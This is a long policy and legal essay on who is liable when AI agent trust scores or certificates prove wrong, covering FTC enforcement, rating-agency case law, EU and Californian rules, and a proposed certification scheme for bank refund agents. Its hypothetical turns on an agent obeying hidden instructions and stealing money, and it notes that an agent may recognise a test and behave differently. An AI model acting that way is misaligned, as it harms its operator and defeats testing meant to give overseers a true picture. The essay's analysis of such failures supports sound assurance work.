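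A seller may also be unable to pay what it owes. The FTC sued Air AI in 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) called the suit possibly the first consumer protection case over the marketing of agentic AI. CFO Dive reported that the settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

Enforcement also depends on political priorities. The FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It may next pursue safety claims by the largest developers. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each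 that also request marketing materials, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic as AI Safety Incidents Trigger Consumer Protection* (2026). A subpoena demands information and doesn't accuse anyone of false advertising, but the investigation could show what evidence the FTC expects companies to have when they call a product "safe".

The bank can't sue under the FTC Act, which gives private parties no right to do so. It also can't use the Lanham Act, the main federal law that lets companies sue over false advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Lanham Act protects companies whose own sales or reputation suffer, but not a business tricked into buying an inferior product. A careful rater, however, could sue under the Act if it lost customers to a competitor's false claims. This may be one of the few legal tools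 that directly protect good raters in a market where buyers can't easily tell good scores from bad ones.

### What the contract leaves

If the bank had bought the score itself, it could sue the rater for breach of contract, but the contract would probably limit what it could recover. Business software often comes "as is", like The Pitstop's free scan. The contract may also exclude indirect losses and cap liability at the last 12 months' fees. If the bank paid $100,000 a year, it could then recover at most $100,000 of its $3 million. Under another common clause, the written contract replaces anything the seller promised earlier, including in its brochures. American courts usually enforce these clauses between businesses, though generally not to protect a seller that committed fraud. German courts are stricter about standard terms.

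A seller can also define its role narrowly. IANS reports that Delve, the company accused of faking SOC 2 evidence, says it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. If a court accepts that division of work, customers with worthless reports may have to sue a small audit firm instead of the start-up whose marketing attracted them.

In the hypothetical case, the bank has no contract with the rater, because the developer paid for the grade. The bank could have asked the rater for a contract before relying on the report. Accountants sometimes sign a letter that lets a named third party rely on their work, usually up to a fixed amount. If the rater believed that an A-rated agent had a 1% chance each year of causing a large loss, a promise to pay up to $1 million would cost it about $10,000 a year on average. A rater that refused to make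 that promise even for several times that amount might be less confident in the grade than it advertises.

### The shoes with the magazine's seal

If the bank has no contract with the rater, its best argument under American law is probably negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the rater carelessly gave it false information. The classic case about a seal of approval is *Hanberry v. Hearst*. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, slipped on a vinyl floor and was severely injured. She sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher, claiming that it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed her claim to proceed because Hearst had presented itself as an independent expert, encouraged shoppers to rely on the seal and profited from it.

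The court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, which would have made it pay even if it had taken every care. The judges reasoned that a magazine approves a general design and shouldn't have to pay when one pair has a manufacturing defect. The same distinction works well for agents. The rater should have noticed if every copy of the agent obeys hidden instructions. But if the bank's staff switched off the approval step after the test, the fault lies in one deployment that the rater never saw.

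The bank has a harder case than Hanberry because it lost money and suffered no physical injury. American courts limit claims for purely financial loss, since a piece of information can reach any number of readers. In 1931 the judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that careless auditors might otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many states now allow a claim only if the claimant belongs to a limited group that the supplier of the information meant to guide, or knew its client would pass the information to. A bank that saw a public badge will probably fail this test. It has a much better chance if the rater knew the developer wanted the report for this bank and this contract.

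The claimant must also prove that the rater's carelessness caused the loss, which can depend on how rare the failure is. Suppose a competent rater would have tested the agent with 100 hidden instructions, and this rater tried none. If the agent obeys 2% of such instructions, a proper test would have had about an 87% chance of catching at least one failure. If the agent obeys only 0.5%, that chance falls to about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A civil court asks what would probably have happened, so in the second case the rater could win by arguing that a proper test would also have produced an "A".

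A Texas lawsuit tests how far this kind of liability reaches. In April 2026 Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued the AI recruiting company Mercor after hackers stole its data. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, they also sued the maker of LiteLLM, a software library the hackers used to get in, and Delve, the company through which LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates. The complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. None of the allegations has been proven.

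Mercor wasn't Delve's customer, so the plaintiffs have only an indirect connection to the company they say faked the evidence. The hackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials and used them to release malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. To hold Delve responsible, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that a genuine audit would have led LiteLLM to protect those credentials. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which people typically received $1 to $5 each. At that rate, the more than 40,000 people affected here would receive roughly $40,000 to $200,000 in total, although the theft of identity documents and interviews could raise the amount.

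### Grades as opinions

The rater's lawyers may argue that an "A" is an opinion about the future, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Credit rating agencies used this defence for years, with some success. It works best for ratings available to the public. In 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected it in a case brought by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, because the agencies had distributed the ratings only to a select group of investors. In 2014 a Californian appeal court let the pension fund CalPERS pursue a claim for negligent misrepresentation against Moody's and S&P. S&P later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million.

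Australian courts went further and found S&P liable after a full trial. S&P had given a AAA rating to complex notes that local councils bought in 2006. The notes lost more than 90% of their value within about two years. The Federal Court found in 2012 that S&P had adopted a crucial assumption from ABN Amro, the bank that created the notes, without checking it properly. An appeal court confirmed in 2014 that S&P had owed the councils a duty of care even though they hadn't paid for the rating. The hypothetical case is similar, particularly if the rater copied the developer's own test results.

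The same defence protects raters from developers who think their score is too low. The software company ZL Technologies sued Gartner over an unflattering position in one of its "Magic Quadrant" charts, and American courts dismissed the claim because the ranking was an opinion. Without this protection, raters would give fewer bad grades for fear of being sued. But in 2023 a federal appeal court held that the security company Malwarebytes could face a claim for labelling a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat", because those words can be factual claims when a security company uses them. A security vendor that publishes a label such as "Critical Risk" for a competitor's agent should therefore have evidence for it.

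### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

European courts have spent more than a decade on a case with far more victims. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system in its role as a notified body, an organisation that a government authorises to do checks required by EU law. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

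Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court said that national law governed when a patient could claim damages from a certifier. The German courts then rejected Schmitt's claim.

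French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

The Court of Justice's emphasis on warning signs would help the bank if the rater had received any. If the rater had heard in March that the agent had obeyed a hidden instruction, and left the "A" in place until the theft in June, its defence would be much weaker than if it had heard nothing. But TÜV Rheinland's duties came from EU law on medical devices. No such law governs private trust scores, so a European bank would have to rely on general negligence rules, which vary between countries and often restrict claims for purely financial loss.

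EU lawmakers have since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices at least once every five years. This duty would be easy to copy for AI agents, because a rater could retest them remotely at any hour.

### What the EU requires of other raters

After the financial crisis, the EU began supervising credit rating agencies rather than relying on lawsuits alone. The agencies must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can inspect and fine them. Regulation 2024/3005 has applied similar supervision to ESG raters since 2 July 2026.

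| | Credit rating agencies | ESG raters |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rigorous and systematic; the agency must check it against past results and publish it | Rigorous and systematic; the rater must publish it but can choose its own |
| Conflicts of interest | No advice to the companies it rates; analysts stay out of talks about fees | No consulting, auditing or credit rating within the same company |
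| Damages | Investors and issuers can claim for intentional or grossly negligent breaches that affect a rating | No special right; national law applies |
| Maximum fine | 20% of yearly turnover | 10% of yearly turnover |

Neither regulation covers trust scores for agents. If they did, Mnemom would have to check its AAA grades against later incidents, as Moody's must check its own against defaults, and AIUC could no longer both help a developer repair an agent and test that agent. Both regulations still let the rated company pay for its rating, so they limit the resulting conflict of interest but don't remove it.

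The right to damages is narrow, because an investor has to prove gross negligence or intent, and show that the breach affected the rating and that the investor relied on the rating with reasonable care. Investors seem to have made little use of this right. If the bank had the same right against its rater, it would still need the rater's internal records to show how the rater worked, and a supervisor with powers like ESMA's could obtain those much more easily.

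### The AI Act and the August deadline

Several sellers present their scores as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, mainly AI in regulated products and AI for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring or assessing a person's creditworthiness. The bank's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides who gets a loan would be.

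The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market, to show that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most purposes in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which is stricter than the rules behind most trust scores when a developer replaces an agent's model.

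A private trust score can't replace any of this. A provider that follows the EU's official harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, and certain EU cybersecurity certificates create the same presumption for the security requirements. A private score creates no such presumption, but the provider can put it in its file as one test result, and a regulator can give it whatever weight the test deserves.

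Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law on which the European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026, delays them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other parts of the Act still took effect in August 2026, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, which is probably the one that matters most for the refund agent.

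Trust3 AI used the August date in its April press release, which TechIntelPro carried. Lynch used it on Product Hunt to launch The Pitstop's compliance scanner, and warned of fines of €35 million. AgentCertified, which competes with AIUC, used it to argue that European companies need more than an AIUC-1 certificate.

| Sales claim | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Trust3 AI: the high-risk rules take effect in August 2026 | Correct when published, but the Commission had proposed a delay five months earlier |
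| Trust3 AI: Trustscore "generates the evidence trail regulators require" | Its records may help with logging and oversight, but they cover only part of what a provider must show |
| The Pitstop: penalties of €35 million or 7% of revenue, with checks mapped to Articles 9–15 | Those maximums apply to banned practices, such as social scoring; for breaches of Articles 9–15 the limit is €15 million or 3% |
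| AgentCertified: Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 impose duties on companies that deploy agents | Only for high-risk systems, and Articles 13 and 14 are mainly duties of the provider |
| AgentCertified: its "Certified" tier is a "defensible position" under the Act | The certificate has no special legal status |

The €35 million figure is especially misleading for the small companies most likely to use a free scanner. Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two limits, rather than the higher one that applies to large companies. For a company with €2 million in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for breaching Articles 9–15 would therefore be €60,000.

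AgentCertified is right about its main point, that an audit of the supplier doesn't fulfil the duties of the company using the agent. But it wrongly says that private operators in critical infrastructure must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The Act expressly exempts that sector from this requirement. Buyers should get legal advice from someone who doesn't sell the certificate.

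### Whether raters should pay for every failure

Under strict liability, the rater would owe the bank $3 million whether or not it had been careless. This would spare the bank from having to prove what a competent test looks like, which is difficult in a field without settled methods. It would also give the rater, which knows far more about its own tests than any court does, a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent losses.

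Suppose a careful test costs $20,000 more than a quick one and cuts the yearly chance of a $3 million loss from 2% to 1%. The careful test is worth doing because it prevents an average of $30,000 in losses a year. A rater that bears none of the loss can keep $20,000 by skipping it. A strictly liable rater would choose the careful test, because skipping it would add an average of $30,000 a year in compensation. But even after testing carefully, it would have to recover the remaining $30,000 of average yearly losses through its fees.

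Strict liability would also make the rater pay for mistakes by the bank's own staff, unless the law limited liability to the version that the rater tested. Many agents share a model, so one flaw can affect many of them at once. If a flaw hit 30 of a rater's 100 agents in the same month, the rater would owe $90 million. A rater with $10 million in assets would go bankrupt and pay its customers about 11 cents on the dollar.

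Raters have refused to accept liability before. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed credit rating agencies to claims by investors if an issuer included their ratings in official offering documents. The agencies could have defended themselves by showing that they had made a reasonable investigation, but they refused to let issuers include the ratings. The market for new public asset-backed securities, whose offering documents had to include ratings, stalled within days. The Securities and Exchange Commission responded by letting issuers leave the ratings out, at first for six months and then indefinitely. The agencies avoided the liability and stayed in the ratings business. They also stayed in Europe after the EU adopted a narrower rule on gross negligence in 2013.

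EU law is moving towards strict liability for software makers but not for raters. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but a rater isn't normally a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so neither the bank nor a customer who lost only money could use it.

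A more workable rule would make the rater pay unless it could prove that it had worked carefully. Workado has to keep the kind of records this defence would need. The rule could also cap liability so that raters could insure themselves, but if the cap were too low, raters would still save money by skipping careful tests. In the example, a strictly liable rater would save money with the quick test unless the cap were above $2 million, because skipping the careful test would add only one percentage point to its chance of having to pay. If careful raters owed nothing, a cap of just over $1 million would be enough, because skipping the careful test would raise that chance from zero to 2%. This assumes that courts can recognise careful work, which would require somebody to first write down what a careful test of an agent involves.

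## Proposals for independent certification

Product certifiers in other industries already follow written rules for working carefully. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers the certifier's conduct and leaves each product's technical requirements to other standards.

### What makes a certifier independent

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can't design, make or maintain the products it certifies, or advise its clients on how to do so. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision. Employees who have advised on a product must stay out of decisions about it for a set period, often two years. The client must report any change that could affect the certificate, which for an agent would include a new model.

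The standard lets a certifier explain its findings, for example by telling a developer that the agent obeyed 30 of 1,000 hidden instructions. The certifier may not design a filter to stop such instructions, because that would be a conflict of interest. Charging the company it certifies is also a conflict of interest, but the standard allows it as long as the certifier manages the conflict.

Accreditation is an outside check that a certifier follows such rules. A national body, such as UKAS in Britain, inspects the certifier's files, watches its staff at work and can suspend its accreditation. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which can't make a profit or compete with the certifiers. Its counterparts in other countries review its work.

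None of the agent certificates on sale appears to come from a certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 to certify agents. The ISO 42001 accreditation that BSI and Sensiba hold doesn't cover tests of a particular agent. AIUC helps developers before an audit. If that help includes designing some of the fixes, AIUC would have to stop either designing fixes or certifying agents to meet ISO/IEC 17065.

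The same gap exists for the largest developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a White House accord of 29 September calls for outside assessments of AI safeguards without defining who may carry them out. A firm could therefore assess controls it helped design. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound.

### California's bargain over legal protection

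California adopted two laws in September 2026 that begin to fill this gap. The better known is SB 813. Under the original 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful. Under the bill, certifiers would also have audited their own independence. The bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was also promoting the idea to lawmakers in other states.

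Legal protection can favour lenient certifiers. In an example with invented numbers, a strict certifier requires repairs that cost $300,000 and cut the developer's expected injury claims from $800,000 to $300,000 a year. A lenient one requires repairs that cost $50,000 and leave the claims at $800,000. A developer that has to pay the claims would choose the strict certifier, because its total cost would be $600,000 instead of $850,000. If either certificate blocked the claims, the developer would choose the lenient certifier and save $250,000, while injured people would bear losses of $800,000.

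As a safeguard, the bill allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That would make certifiers more careful only if somebody traced the harm to the system and the attorney general acted.

The final law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such protection. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These verifiers can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result. A verifier could still expect to lose a client's future business after a bad report.

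The state won't write a safety standard either. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. An earlier version of the bill would have had a seven-member commission write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The final law instead uses working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

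The January version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), also required verifiers to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer met their requirements, but the final law does not. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on how many systems failed or later caused harm. A bank therefore could not use these reports to judge how well a verifier's approvals predict safety.

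Removing the legal protection also gave developers less reason to take part in a voluntary scheme. The trade group TechNet had already complained that the January version lacked clear incentives. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The scheme will probably attract careful developers only if large customers or insurers ask for the assessments.

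The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, and the state can remove those who break the rules (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An early draft would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends.

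SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a private trust score for a refund agent will probably fall outside it, so its seller won't have to register.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a federal draft

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to hire outside auditors. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a draft Great American AI Act that would create licensed verifiers for the whole country:

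| | California, SB 813 | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, every year | Large frontier developers, every six months |
| What do auditors check? | Risks, using methods the verifier proposes | Compliance with the law | Compliance with the law, and whether safeguards are adequate |
| Who hires the auditor? | The assessed company | The developer | The developer |
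| Who checks the auditor? | A state agency designates verifiers and can remove them | The law sets requirements for independence and experience | A federal centre licenses verifiers and can revoke licences |
| What follows a bad result? | No automatic consequence | The auditor reports it, and the developer publishes a summary | The centre can refer the case for enforcement |

Buyers of agent certificates should know that the Illinois rule lets developers redact the reports. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted copies. An auditor could therefore find a serious problem that the state never reads about.

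Proposals differ over how to stop a dangerous system. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the federal draft would let attorneys general seek a court order, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a release, and OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

Other states may follow. A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office accredit verifiers, and the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study of verification, due by 1 November 2026, that could extend to licensing. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". But the compulsory audits in Illinois and the federal draft cover the developers of the most powerful models. The bank's supplier probably builds its agent on such a model, so neither would require anyone to test how the agent handles refunds.

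### Access for auditors and a neutral way to assign them

An auditor who can only talk to an agent learns less than one who can read its traces and internal records. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, therefore proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. They range from audits with limited time and access to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

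AVERI designed the levels for frontier developers, but a similar label would help a bank tell a week of outside testing from a deeper investigation. However, buyers could take a high level to mean that a product is safe, when it only describes how thoroughly evaluators examined it. The Common Criteria scheme for security products has the same problem, because its seven assurance levels measure the depth of the evaluation, not how secure the product is.

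A deep audit can still be lenient if the developer chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. The design closely resembles the reforms that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Anthropic has also supported pooled funding, as part of a wider proposal that the California Assembly committee describes.

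A weakness of the clearinghouse's fee system is that joining would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out and hire its own auditor. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would need either legal authority or customers who refused to accept other audits.

### Non-profit labs and a mark for loyal agents

The Responsible AI Institute (2026), which calls itself the world's largest responsible AI non-profit, launched TrustX for Finance in June to bring "verifiable trust" to autonomous AI in financial services. In November it added the TrustX Assurance Lab, which it describes as an independent, vendor-neutral place to test the controls on such systems (Responsible AI Institute, 2026).

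A non-profit certifier has no shareholders but still needs income. TRUSTe, for example, was still a non-profit when it allegedly began to skip reviews. A bank should ask the lab how much of its income comes from companies whose products it tests, and whether those companies can keep a bad result private.

The planned rating service from Stanford and Consumer Reports would assess whether an agent acts in the interests of the person using it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* proposes testing this in sandboxes with LLM judges. For example, a tester could ask a shopping agent to choose between two products, then repeat the test after adding a secret commission for the worse one. The agent would fail if it switched its recommendation to the worse product.

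Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants disagreed about whether a "Loyal Agent" mark should have three tiers or a simple pass. They also discussed who might award it, including Consumer Reports or a new professional association. The mark is still an idea. It would suit an agent that a customer sends to argue for a refund, but it would be of limited use for a bank's refund agent, because that agent works for the bank.

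Governments are at an early stage too. The UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, launched a focus group on 9 July 2026 to develop frameworks for keeping agents identifiable and under human control. The ITU uses such groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). In the United States, the standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 that emphasizes security, identity and making agents work together. Better identification would help a certifier establish which agent it had tested, but it wouldn't show how the agent behaves.

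### Standards bodies started by sellers

Sellers of trust scores have moved faster. On 11 August 2026, Trust3 AI, which sells Trustscore, issued a press release announcing the AI Trust and Security Consortium. *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) describes the consortium as an "independent, peer-governed" standards initiative for companies that use AI.

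Companies often help write good technical standards because they know the products best. But a seller with too much influence could write a standard around what its own software already measures. For example, a standard that emphasised ownership records and documentation would favour Trustscore over a product that tests agents by attacking them. A buyer can judge the consortium's independence by looking at who pays for it, who can vote, and whether Trust3 AI's competitors and customers can outvote the company.

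The draft internet protocol AGTP-TRUST has a similar origin, as its author works for the company Nomotic. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers. Tier 1 agents have verified their identity, for instance by proving control of an internet domain. Tier 2 agents only claim to belong to an organisation, and Tier 3 agents are experimental. An agent can also have a signed and dated trust score between 0 and 1.

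"Tier 1 (Verified)" could easily mislead a buyer, because it concerns identity, not conduct. A fraudster who controls a domain could pass that check. The behavioural evidence is in the score, and Hood deliberately lets each provider use its own formula, as each credit bureau does. A score of 0.8 from one provider may therefore correspond to 0.6 from another, even though both use the same scale.

Hood's draft would standardise some useful details, such as the date and signature on each score. However, it would require every Tier 1 agent to use a package format called ".nomo", whose name suggests a link to Nomotic. If Nomotic controls the format, it could benefit from the requirement. Hood describes the draft's method for calculating scores as a placeholder. Anyone can submit an internet draft, so publication doesn't mean that the Internet Engineering Task Force has approved it. This one expires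 on 30 December 2026 unless Hood renews it.

### A certificate for a refund agent

One scheme could combine the better parts of these proposals. Suppose a group of large banks agrees to accept certificates for customer service agents only if a central office issued them. Banks, developers and consumer groups write the standard, and none of them has a majority. The numbers below are invented, except for the probabilities calculated from them.

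The certificate covers refunds of up to $500 in English-language chats. It lists the agent's exact model, harness, instructions and tools. It no longer applies if a bank raises the limit to $5,000 or adds a payment tool.

The office picks one of eight accredited firms at random to do the testing and pays it a fixed fee. A firm that has advised the developer in the past two years can't take part.

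**Undisclosed tests.** The tester runs the agent in a copy of a bank's systems, with 1,000 hidden-instruction attacks and 2,200 ordinary refund requests. To detect unequal treatment, the tester divides the ordinary requests into two groups of 1,100 that differ only in the customer's apparent nationality. All testers share some tests so that the office can compare their results, and the rest are new. The office publishes tests after retiring them.

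An agent gets an A if no more than four attacks succeed, and a B if five to twelve do. Banks can let an A agent make refunds alone, but a person must approve a B agent's refunds. If the attacks are independent, the chances are:

| True success rate of attacks | A | B | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 56% | under 1% |
| 1% | 3% | 76% | 21% |
| 2% | almost 0% | 4% | 96% |

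A developer whose agent has a true rate of 0.5% could keep trying until it got an A. In three attempts, it would have about an 82% chance of getting one (1 − 0.56³), so the office has to count every attempt on the same version, not just the best one.

**Repeat checks.** A second firm repeats a random 20% of the tests on the same version of the agent. If 200 agents were each tested four times a year, about 20 of each firm's tests would be repeated, enough to identify a firm that was consistently lenient. The office stops sending agents to any firm identified this way. Developers must keep the tested version available for 90 days, which may require an agreement with the company that hosts the model.

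**Incidents by grade.** Banks would report every unauthorised refund and data leak, along with the number of sessions, and the office would publish the totals for A and B agents. If A agents average two minor incidents a year and B agents average four, about a dozen agents in each grade could be enough to reveal the difference. The office would need more if a few agents caused most of the incidents. Showing that the grades predict rare losses of millions of dollars would take far longer.

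The certificate expires when the developer changes the model. After an urgent security fix, the agent has a visible "provisional" status for 30 days, so that developers have no reason to delay the fix. A serious incident suspends the certificate until a different firm has retested the agent.

### The cost and who should pay it

If the model changes three times a year, a certificate might cost:

| Item | Yearly cost per agent |
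|---|---|
| Running 3,200 test sessions at $0.50 each | $1,600 |
| Writing new tests | $15,000 |
| 150 hours of expert time at $150 | $22,500 |
| Three shorter retests after model changes, at $14,100 each | $42,300 |
| Repeating 20% of all these tests | $16,280 |
| Central office and incident register, at $2 million for 200 agents | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$107,680** |

The retests cost more than the first test, so a developer that changes models less often would pay less. Computing is a tiny part of the cost. Most of the money pays people to write tests, set up the systems and read traces, so a certifier that charged $5,000 would probably have to skip much of that work.

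For a single bank facing a possible $3 million loss, the certificate would have to cut the yearly chance of that loss by about 3.6 percentage points to pay for itself. If 20 banks used the same configuration, a cut of about 0.18 points at each would be enough. Testing a widely used agent once is also much cheaper than 20 banks each running their own first tests at $39,100. The full scheme may not be worth its cost for an agent built for one bank, unless that agent can move large sums.

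Desai warns that expensive assurance would shut out small developers. A pooled fee can reduce this problem because the office can charge small developers less. If half the developers were small and paid $30,000 each, the others would have to pay about $185,000 each. Large developers might then prefer a cheaper certifier, so the scheme would still depend on the banks refusing other certificates. Competition law may restrict an agreement to do so, particularly if the banks used it to exclude a competitor's product. Clear criteria and open access for developers would make the agreement easier to defend.

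### Objections to the design

The tests may not represent real attacks. If all 1,000 are variations on 20 tricks, they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent attacks, and the probabilities for each grade would be too optimistic. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. Using real past cases would help with both problems, but only the incident register could show whether the grades predict real incidents.

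A narrow scope makes the result clear but leaves other harms untested. An agent graded A for handling refunds might give terrible advice about debt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. To reduce that risk, the office could print the exact scope beside the grade and give consumer groups a say in what to test next.

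Secret tests also make it harder for a developer to challenge a wrong result. The office could let an independent reviewer examine the disputed traces and order a retest with new questions. But a small developer might lose a contract while it waited for the outcome.

Banks might hide incidents as well, to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. If banks using agents graded A reported only half their incidents and banks using agents graded B reported all of them, the A agents would look twice as safe as they were. Publishing totals by grade without naming banks would make honest reporting easier. The office could also compare the reports with upheld complaints and reversed payments at a random sample of banks, and bar banks from using the certificates if they hid incidents.
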